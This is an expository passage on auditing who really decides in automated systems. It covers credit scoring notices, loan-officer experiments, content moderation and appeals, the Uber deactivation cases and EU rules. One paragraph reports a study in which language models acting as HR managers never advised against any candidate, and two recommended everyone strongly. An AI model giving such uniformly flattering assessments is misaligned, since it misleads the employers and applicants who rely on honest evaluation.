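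For automatic declines, one method in the commentary compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. The table does this for an applicant who scored 540 on a simple invented scorecard, 20 points short of referral to an officer.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above 560 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 110 | 145 | −35 |
| Card balances | 135 | 145 | −10 |
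| Length of credit history | 155 | 140 | +15 |
| Time in current job | 140 | 135 | +5 |
| Total | 540 | 565 | −25 |

The notice should list late payments first. With average points for that factor, she would have scored 575 and reached an officer. Average points for card balances would have brought her only to 550. It would be wrong for the notice to cite her short time in her job as the reason, since that factor helped her.

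Points do not add up so neatly in a more complex model, but an auditor can still rerun the model. The auditor takes a sample of declined applications, changes the factors listed in each notice to ordinary passing values, and scores the applications again. If many still fail, the notices probably omit something important. A few failures prove little, because some applicants have more problems than a notice can usefully list. The changed values must also make sense together, since a model may produce odd scores for an applicant with no debts and high monthly repayments.

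An officer's reasons are harder to test, because the officer may choose them from a menu after deciding. An auditor can use the log to rule some out. If the reason on the notice is "insufficient income" but the log shows that the officer never opened the payslips or looked at the income field, that reason did not come from the officer's review.

The show-or-hide trial is a stronger test. At the invented lender, officers refused 285 applicants with the recommendation visible, and would not have refused about 65 of them without it. Suppose many of the notices for those refusals give only "short employment history". If officers approved 30% of applicants with a short history when the recommendation was hidden and 5% when it was visible, the history alone did not decide those cases. All these applicants were in the gray band, so the lender should also have given the scored factors that led the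 tool to recommend declining.

### What has replaced SR 11-7

SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, was the main US guidance on banks' use of models until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with joint guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and influence examine a model critically and get it changed. It warns that even a sound model is risky if people misuse it. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices caused by poor model management. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

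The guidance has two exclusions that affect an audit of decision rights. It does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), so it does not apply to a language model that summarises loan files for officers. It also excludes rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A credit score is a model, but a rule that declines everyone with a recent bankruptcy may not be, so a bank that audits only its models could miss the rule that decides the most applications.

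The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin on the change, also withdrew the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The override formulas and the advice on referral bands are therefore no longer official guidance, though they remain useful definitions. The 2021 card handbook, which the OCC still listed in July 2026, contains the same two kinds of override. The agencies said in April that they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Lenders' duties under Regulation B remain the same.

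### What happens when lenders get more discretion

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment on adding human judgement to a credit model. The 428 lenders in the experiment were companies that let their business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network gave each customer a score and a recommended credit line. On 30 November 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider to raise or lower the recommended line.

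The slider mattered because office procedure required many lenders to have the platform's credit report before approving a loan. Some had to follow the report's recommendation strictly, and others needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report to match the lender's own view, which gave staff more real authority.

Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model's recommendations by 18% more than the control group did. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and their total lending did not rise. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's. The gain came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, for which the model had the least information. The extra discretion did not improve results for public companies or for private companies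 with accounts.

Judgement also served other aims. When several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider accepted worse credit risks but won more orders. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports lower credit risk and higher sales overall. An auditor who looked only at defaults would fault some decisions the lender had good reason to make.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the slider from the effect of encouragement, because the lenders with the slider also received an email and the offer of a webinar encouraging them to use private information. It lasted only two months, and one author sat on the platform's advisory board. Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. A bank that built such a feature without logging it would have no record of its staff's disagreements.

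More recent work suggests that encouragement alone may help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. Such encouragement differs from an override quota because an officer can follow it by reading a file carefully and agreeing with the recommendation.

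### What happens when software decides alone

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports a large experiment in which a US car lender randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or to software that did the whole job. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, both in relative terms. An early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), gives a default rate of 23.5% for the human-underwritten loans, so the software reduced it by about 1.6 percentage points. The software also charged higher interest rates.

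Human underwriters and the automated system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, according to the published version of *Rise of the Machines* (2025). The humans did worse on riskier and more complex loans, which lenders commonly refer to officers. The gap was also wider at thresholds where the underwriters' interests conflicted with the lender's. The underwriters earned commission, and the lender restricted high-risk borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value, so underwriters had a reason to favour risky loans just inside the limit. Auditors should look for loans that cluster at such limits and scores that cluster above a cut-off.

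This result is compatible with Costello and colleagues' finding. They gave people more room to adjust a model's advice, while the car lender compared people with software that replaced them. Neither experiment compared bank officers who use a model with the same model deciding alone.

The software's advantage may also depend on stable conditions. Khoei (2025) found that, judged by later defaults, automated car-loan underwriting became substantially worse relative to human underwriting during the COVID-19 pandemic. A lender that had stopped referring cases to human underwriters would have had few experienced ones to turn to.

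Slides for *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describe a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that has tried three arrangements. People made its decisions until 2020, AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then loan officers have decided with AI recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into numbers, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. Costello and colleagues found a similar pattern, with gains from discretion coming where the model lacked information.

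### Who gets the credit

Profits and default rates are weak evidence of which applicants get loans. In the car-loan study, the software and the underwriters acquired about the same number of loans, but the researchers did not see the refused applications, so they could not tell whether the two turned away different people. A lower default rate helps the lender and borrowers who would otherwise have lost their cars, but it does not help applicants who were wrongly refused.

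In the slider experiment, discretion moved credit towards businesses with lower scores, but the result may not apply to consumers. An older study of one bank's loans, *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, found that strict use of the bank's own score would have refused more people with low to moderate incomes than either a simple judgemental system or a standard credit-bureau score. This is a reason to check how a cut-off affects poorer applicants, but results from one lender's model cannot show that scores in general exclude them.

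Human review does not reliably protect applicants from a biased score. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who included banking professionals, followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

To find out who gains from its officers' discretion, a lender has to keep its refused applications and record each one's original score, the stage at which it failed and who could have approved it. The lender can then compare approval rates by income and by protected group under the software's recommendations, the officers' actual decisions and a blind review. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race or sex, so they often have to estimate these from names and addresses. Small differences between groups may therefore result from errors in the estimates.

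## Auditing content moderation and account suspensions

A harmful post may reach most of its audience within hours, whereas a lender can take a day over a loan application. Platforms therefore let software act first on many cases, and people review some of them afterwards. An auditor has to find out which cases people review, and whether the reviewers can still change anything that matters to the person affected.

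### Following a post from detection to appeal

Suppose a social network flags 100,000 posts in a week. Software finds 90,000 of them and users report the other 10,000. The software gives each post it finds a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to break a rule. It removes the 40,000 that score 95 or more and takes no action on the 10,000 that score below 60. The remaining 40,000 and the 10,000 user-reported posts go into a queue for moderators, and the network shows all 50,000 to fewer people while they wait. Moderators review 20,000. After seven days, the software closes the other 30,000 cases, and the network keeps showing those posts to fewer people.

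| What happened | Posts | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Software removed the post | 40,000 | The software and whoever chose 95 |
| Software took no action | 10,000 | The software and whoever chose 60 |
| A moderator removed the post | 12,000 | The moderator, in at least some cases |
| A moderator cleared the post | 8,000 | The moderator, though the post had already lost some of its audience |
| The case closed unread | 30,000 | The queue order, the staffing level and the seven-day rule |

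At the end of the week, 82,000 posts were gone or had reduced reach. Moderators had decided 12,000 of those cases, or about 15%.

Reduced reach is the easiest step to miss, because the author still sees the post and may assume the lack of replies means few people were interested. It can also do as much damage as removal. If a platform reduces the reach of a post about a road closure and a moderator clears it two days later, the road may have already reopened. The auditor should ask the engineers for every label that lowers a post in people's feeds, and compare each post's views before and after the label.

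The auditor traces a random sample of restricted posts backwards, as with rejected job applicants. Besides the usual fields of a decision log, the network should record what flagged each post, when its reach fell, where it entered the queue, and what the author was told. It also has to keep a copy of the post and the conversation around it, because nobody can check a removal without them.

### Automated detection and automated decision

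Detection means finding a post that may break a rule, and the decision is what to do with it. A platform can automate either without the other. If software flags a post and a moderator reads it and removes it, only the detection is automated. If software removes a post that a user reported, only the decision is automated.

Some cases are harder to classify. Many platforms keep digital fingerprints of images that moderators have banned, and remove new copies automatically. A person decided that the original image broke the rules, but software decided that the new post did too. This is reasonable for images that are illegal wherever they appear, but riskier for propaganda pictures, because a journalist may use the same picture in a report that criticises it, and the moderator who banned the original never saw that report.

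A moderator's name in the log does not prove that the moderator made the decision. If the screen shows "hate speech, 91%" with the removal button already selected, the auditor needs the tests used for loan officers, such as a blind review, to find out whether the moderator is deciding or just accepting the recommendation.

### What moderators never reach

The invented network sorts its moderation queue by how many people it expects to see each post. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but moderators mostly read posts from popular accounts and rarely reach posts from small ones. Whoever chose the sort order therefore largely chose which authors get a human decision. A shortage of moderators in one language also makes human decisions rare for everyone who posts in it.

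To estimate how many harmless posts this affects, the auditor can take a random sample of the cases that closed unread. Suppose moderators read 500 of the 30,000, without seeing the scores, and find that 300 broke no rule. That is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. It would mean that around 18,000 harmless posts lost part of their audience in one week. The network's figures on moderators' accuracy would not include any of them.

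### What the Digital Services Act makes platforms report

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives outsiders some of the information an auditor would want. A platform must generally send the affected user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The statement must cover the facts and the rule behind the decision, how the user can challenge it, and whether the platform used automation to detect the content or make the decision. Online platforms other than small companies must also send these statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public Transparency Database.

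The database has separate fields for detection and decision. The platform marks automated detection as yes or no, and the decision as "not automated", "partially automated" or "fully automated".

The middle option can be interpreted in different ways. For the same work by the same moderators, the invented network could report its 12,000 moderator removals as "not automated" because a person pressed the button, or as "partially automated" because the software supplied a score. The 30,000 unread cases are a bigger problem, because the network might file no statements for them at all if it regards reduced reach as a temporary precaution. An auditor should therefore compare a sample of statements with the internal log.

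Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted to the database in its first 100 days. When they compared these records with the platforms' own transparency reports, they found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure gave platforms wide discretion over what to disclose. Both studies cover the database's early months, and the Commission has since changed the system, so they are poor evidence of how a given platform reports today. There is still good reason not to rank platforms by their share of "fully automated" decisions, since part of any difference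 may come from how each company fills in the form.

Platforms must also publish regular reports, and the largest must do so twice a year. The reports must cover the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, the number of complaints, the median time to decide them, and how many decisions the platform reversed. Common templates have applied to data from July 2025, and the first reports to use them were due in early 2026. The act itself sets no formula for the error rate, so a reader needs to know which decisions the platform checked, who checked them, and whether those people could see the original result.

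Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a decision. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and may not rely solely on automated means. Software can still sort complaints and suggest answers, but a person must be involved in the appeal, even if nobody was involved in the original decision. That person adds very little if they see only the original score and an option to uphold the decision.

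### What appeals can and cannot show

The usual measure is the overturn rate:

overturn rate = appeals that reversed the decision ÷ appeals decided.

Authors appealed 2,000 of the invented network's 40,000 automatic removals, and moderators reversed 800, an overturn rate of 40%. A critic could claim that the software is wrong 40% of the time, while the network could divide the 800 reversals by all 40,000 removals and claim an error rate of 2%.

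Both would be wrong, because nobody has checked the other 38,000 removals. Even if moderators decided every appeal correctly, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2%, if all the unchallenged removals were right, to 97%, if they were all wrong.

People who appeal differ from people who don't. Many who don't appeal know they broke a rule. Others don't notice the restriction, can't understand the appeal form in their language, or no longer care about the post by the time an appeal could succeed. Account suspensions probably draw more appeals because more is at stake.

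Random re-review avoids this problem. The auditor draws 400 of the 40,000 automatic removals and mixes in posts that the software left alone, so reviewers cannot assume every post was removed. Two moderators judge each post without seeing the score or the outcome, and a third settles disagreements. Suppose they find that 48 of the 400 removals were wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
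| Overturn rate | 800 of 2,000 appeals | 40% |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 800 of 40,000 removals | 2% |
| Error rate from random re-review | 48 of 400 sampled removals | 12% (95% interval about 9% to 16%) |

The software wrongly removed about 4,800 posts and appeals restored 800 of them, so roughly five in six wrongful removals stood. Two moderators who each read all 400 removals at three minutes a post would need 40 hours in total, plus time for the posts mixed in.

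Appeals are more useful for identifying what kind of mistake the software makes. If 300 of the 800 reversals involved people who quoted a slur to condemn it, the network can search the unchallenged removals for the same pattern and restore those posts too. A random sample of 400 might contain only a few such cases.

A fall in the overturn rate is as ambiguous as a fall in the override rate, and could also happen because a longer appeal form discourages people from appealing. To check whether the moderators who handle appeals have begun to defer to the software, the network can have other reviewers re-read a sample of rejected appeals without seeing the earlier decisions.

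### Uber's fine for automatic deactivations

The largest penalty so far for automated account suspensions is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026 for suspending drivers. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, says the case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, took the complaints to France's regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

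The same complaint had already led to two other fines. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists a €10 million fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and a €290 million fine in July 2024 for transferring personal data outside the EU.

The 2026 decision concerns Uber's automated systems, which shut drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the low ratings persisted. The authority found what the CNIL calls a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, and drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were closed. The authority therefore held that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions with significant effects. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

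Uber rejects much of this. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. It says suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them, were usually brief, and that a person reviewed these cases before any permanent deactivation. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also says few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations for low ratings in Europe in 2021.

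The brevity of a suspension is a weak defence to the charge of automation, and is more relevant to the size of the fine. A review before permanent deactivation does not change who made the first decision, and a driver suspended for three days loses three days' income even if a person then restores the account.

Good logs could settle the factual dispute over permanent deactivations. For each of the 126 drivers, Uber would need to show who opened the case, what they looked at and when, and whether the account closed before or after that. The figure of 126 is a poor measure of the scale of the case because it covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a total, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

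The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not per driver. Rijo gives that turnover as about €44.5 billion. The fine is about 1.85% of that, and the legal maximum is 4%.

The EDPB reported in October that Uber had stopped the violations and had appealed. No court has yet given a final ruling. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

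A separate Dutch claim also covers how Uber allocates and prices rides. According to the summons in Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, Uber's software decides without human involvement which driver gets each ride and how much the ride pays. The foundation is claiming on behalf of people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020. It cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These are the claimant's figures, and they imply that about half the drivers did not lose. But an audit that looks only at closed accounts would miss such losses, because software can cut a driver's income by offering fewer rides without suspending the account, much as a post can lose its audience without being removed.

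### When the human check is symbolic

The authority found that no person took part in the decisions that led to the 2026 fine. Organisations that employ reviewers can learn more from an earlier case, in which Uber said its staff had checked each decision.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against Uber and a rival, Ola. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for fraud. Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

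For three of the four drivers, the court held that the decision was solely automated. Uber's risk team worked in Kraków, but the company had not explained how its staff had influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or figures of staff speaking to a driver after a warning and then deciding whether to close the account. The fourth driver had a personal interview before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

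The court described the reviews as not "much more than a purely symbolic act", reversing the lower court on this point. The quotation comes from Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

The protocols did not help Uber because they showed only what its staff were supposed to do. An interview is good evidence of a real decision because it can bring in facts that the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a detour. But an interviewer who reads a script and closes the account regardless of the answers would be no better than the reviewers in Kraków. No social network could interview 20,000 authors a week, but a moderator who reads the whole conversation around a post also gains information that the score may not reflect.

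The court also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions, including the factors used and their weight, and rejected its argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU, Uber sent two drivers more detail about the human review that the court had already dismissed, but nothing meaningful about how the software had profiled them. In October 2023 a district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not complying fully, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

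In these rulings, the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so a company has to explain less once a person plays a real part, even if the software's score still carries great weight. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, and points out that Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader one. The criticism is persuasive, because a driver needs to know about a score just as much when it strongly influenced a human decision as when it replaced one.

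### The Platform Work Directive

For people who work through apps, the European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than the GDPR. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision. It has no exception for short suspensions.

Platforms must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions, and those staff need the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this work. Fear of a supervisor can otherwise discourage overrides, as it did in Polish job centres. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives involved.

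Article 11 closes the gap that Metikoš identified. Workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system has taken "or supported", and a contact person to discuss it with. If a platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. It has two weeks to answer a request for review. But Article 11 does not cover workers who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation, and self-employed drivers who sell rides to consumers may well be among them. They would still benefit from the rule that a person must decide.

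The table compares the Dutch outcomes with what the directive would probably require.

| How the platform closed the account | Dutch outcome under the GDPR | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software suspended the driver for suspected fraud | Unlawful, according to the authority, though Uber has appealed | Not allowed, however brief the suspension |
| Staff confirmed the software's finding without contacting the driver | Solely automated, because Uber could not show real involvement | Unclear, because a person formally took the decision |
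| Staff interviewed the driver first | Not solely automated | Probably allowed |

The directive's main weakness is in the middle row. Article 10 does not specify what a person must do for the decision to count as theirs, so courts may have to look at the same kind of evidence as in Amsterdam. Under the strict rule in the first row, if a customer reports at three in the morning that a driver is drunk, the platform needs somebody on duty who can suspend the account at once. Large companies can afford a night shift, but a small delivery app may find it hard.

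Data protection authorities will enforce these rules where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of 4% of turnover, which also applied to Uber.

### Where the directive applies so far

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and private companies have no duties under it in a member state until that state has done so. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by the day before the deadline. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) puts the final count at four and reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

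Progress on the EU Platform Work Directive is uneven elsewhere. The Czech government has published a draft whose main provisions it expects to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany had not published a draft by late September, when its upper house asked the federal government for a bill (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

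Simet and Bacciarelli cite a figure of about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. If software closes a driver's account this month, the driver in most member states still has to rely on the GDPR and whatever protection national law already offers.

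## Deciding who should hold each right

When an audit finds an authority shift, giving the decision back to staff can be a mistake. Officers at the invented lender lost authority to the recommendation but also made fewer mistakes with it, so hiding it from them would lead to more bad loans and more good applicants being refused.

The lender can also hand the decision to the system openly, which means telling applicants that software decides, naming someone responsible for the results, and accepting the legal duties that come with automated decisions. Or it can divide the decision, so that people decide some cases, or some parts of each case, and the system decides the rest.

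Leaving things as they are is the hardest choice to defend, because the system decides even though nobody chose to let it, and the records name a person who did not really decide. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a warning that people in this position can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures that began in the system.

### Evidence for giving the system more authority

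Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. This matters because the median worker left after only 99 days, including several weeks of paid training at the start.

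The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Among the 445 managers, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

Some applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens stayed roughly 14% longer and yellows 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Six of the firms also recorded output per hour, and there was no sign that exceptions brought in faster workers.

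The study was observational, and Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. The result did hold, however, where there were at least as many green applicants as hires. Managers may also have more relevant knowledge when they fill complex jobs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that field studies like this one do not show that a language model's assessments are valid or that less discretion is always better. Since managers still chose among the green applicants, the study supports limiting exceptions more than it supports hiring by test score alone.

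*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks. It pools 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| People and AI together, compared with | *g* |
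|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| AI alone, on tasks where AI was better | −0.54 |
| People alone, on tasks where people were better | +0.46 |

In one set of experiments, AI correctly classified 73% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI, while people who are worse at it often overrule the AI when it is right.

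An organisation needs to know how well a tool does alone before it can decide whether staff should still make the final decision. It is not enough for a vendor to show that staff do better with the tool than without it.

The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers. They again find that people with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with AI alone uses 171 of the 1,955 results. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, most of them probably tested models well behind today's best.

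### What people can add

People are most useful when they have information the system lacks. A recruiter can phone an applicant and learn why she left her last job. In the loan-officer experiments, discretion helped most where the model had little information. People can also notice when a case is unlike those the system was trained on. Many cases were like this during the pandemic, when the performance of automated car-loan underwriting fell relative to that of human underwriters.

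A system also repeats its errors across every case. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their recruiters err independently, all five will reject only about one good applicant in 3,000. If all five use the same model with the same settings, they will all reject the same 20%.

In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine language models acted as an HR manager and never advised against a candidate. Two of them gave every candidate the same "strongly recommend". Those models are now old, but a popular model with a similar fault could affect thousands of vacancies. But a repeated error is also easier to correct. If an auditor finds that a model misreads foreign qualifications, one change can fix the problem everywhere, whereas fifty recruiters with different prejudices would each have to be corrected separately. The risk of repeated errors is therefore mainly a reason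 to avoid systems that nobody audits.

Another reason to involve people is contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision and get it changed. But contestability requires only that someone with the power to change the decision hears the challenge, so software could still make the first decision. An appeal is enough where reversing the decision can still undo the harm.

Legitimacy is different because greater accuracy does not guarantee it. Poland's Constitutional Court objected to the job centres' tool because the government had made a choice that belonged to parliament, and a more accurate tool would have had the same defect. Similarly, people may accept dismissal by a manager who has heard their side but reject it when it is decided by a score. This is a good reason to keep some decisions human even if that makes them less accurate, but only if the manager really decides, because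 signing an unread file only makes the decision look legitimate.

### When people and AI do better together

A person and an algorithm together can do better than either alone if each has information the other lacks and the recommendation takes this into account. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with an online game in which 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. A perfectly rational decision-maker with either piece of information alone would get 76% of decisions right.

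Participants knew that every engineer was a good hire. They were much less sure about the others, since 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were good. The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. The "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of this calculation, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway.

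The two algorithms gave different advice only on type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring them. Without the engineers, fewer than half were good, so the complementary algorithm recommended against hiring type E applicants.

| Recommendation | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
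| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

People using the predictive algorithm did about as well as it could have done alone. People using the complementary algorithm did better than either they or the algorithm could have done alone. They also overrode it more often, because they rightly ignored its advice on engineers.

The participants could look up exactly how role and personality determined who was good, which no real manager can do. Designing such a tool for real decisions requires knowing where people make mistakes without help. McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the algorithm on those mistakes. The lender could start with its blind reviews, once loan outcomes show which of the officers' judgements were wrong.

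Combining a person's judgment with a tool's recommendation can do harm when both rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat a recommendation as independent of what they already know. Suppose a recruiter gives an applicant an even chance of doing well, then sees a career gap that should reduce the chance to one in three. The tool gives a low score because of the same gap. If the recruiter treats the score as fresh evidence of equal strength, the odds fall from 1:2 to 1:4, and the applicant's chance drops to one in five even though the score added no new information.

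Another approach is to divide the cases between people and the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI itself, mostly because they trusted their own judgement too much. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases made almost no difference.

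The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best policy would still send a substantial but much smaller share of cases to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They based this estimate on the earlier participants' results, not on a new experiment. The task also had a known right answer, so it differs from a moderator's task of deciding whether a false statement is satire or whether it breaks a rule.

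An organisation can also divide a decision by task. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, AI interviewed applicants and recruiters decided whom to hire. The transcripts suggest that the AI's interviews were more consistent than people's and gathered more information relevant to hiring. A 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although it cannot show that the division caused them.

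### How authority affects effort

Giving a system final authority over a decision can also reduce the effort people put into informing that decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) show this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, using a model adapted from Aghion and Tirole's in which the principal, here an employer, gives final authority to either a person or an AI.

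Suppose the best applicant for the employer is worth 100 to it, and the recruiter's favourite is worth 90. The recruiter gains 1 if the favourite gets the job and 0.5 if the employer's best applicant does. The other applicants are so unsuitable that nobody would choose an applicant at random. The tool identifies the employer's best applicant 40% of the time and otherwise finds nothing. The recruiter can find out who is who with probability *e*, but the effort lowers the recruiter's payoff by *e*²/2, or by *e* at the margin.

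If the recruiter has the last word, finding out brings a gain of 1. Not finding out still brings an average of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, because the recruiter can follow the tool. The difference is 0.8, so the recruiter chooses *e* = 0.8, and the employer's expected payoff is

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 80.

If the tool has the last word, the recruiter's findings matter only in the 60% of cases where the tool finds nothing. Effort falls to 0.6, and the employer's payoff is

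0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 90 = 72.4.

If the recruiter had kept working as hard as before, the payoff would have been 83.2. An employer who ignored the effect on effort would therefore expect to gain 3.2 from the change but would lose 7.6.

| How often the tool succeeds | Payoff if the recruiter has the last word | Payoff if the tool has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80.0 | 72.4 |
| 80% | 86.0 | 83.6 |
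| 95% | 92.4 | 95.2 |

With these numbers, the tool should make the final decision only if it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. Even a free tool may not be worth having, because without one this recruiter would always find out which candidate is which, and the employer would get 90.

Athey and colleagues show that an employer might prefer a less reliable tool, or one biased against the recruiter's interests, so that the recruiter keeps making an effort. That may be profitable, but it would be hard to justify to applicants harmed by the tool's errors. Rewarding recruiters for careful work is a better way to motivate them. Athey told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

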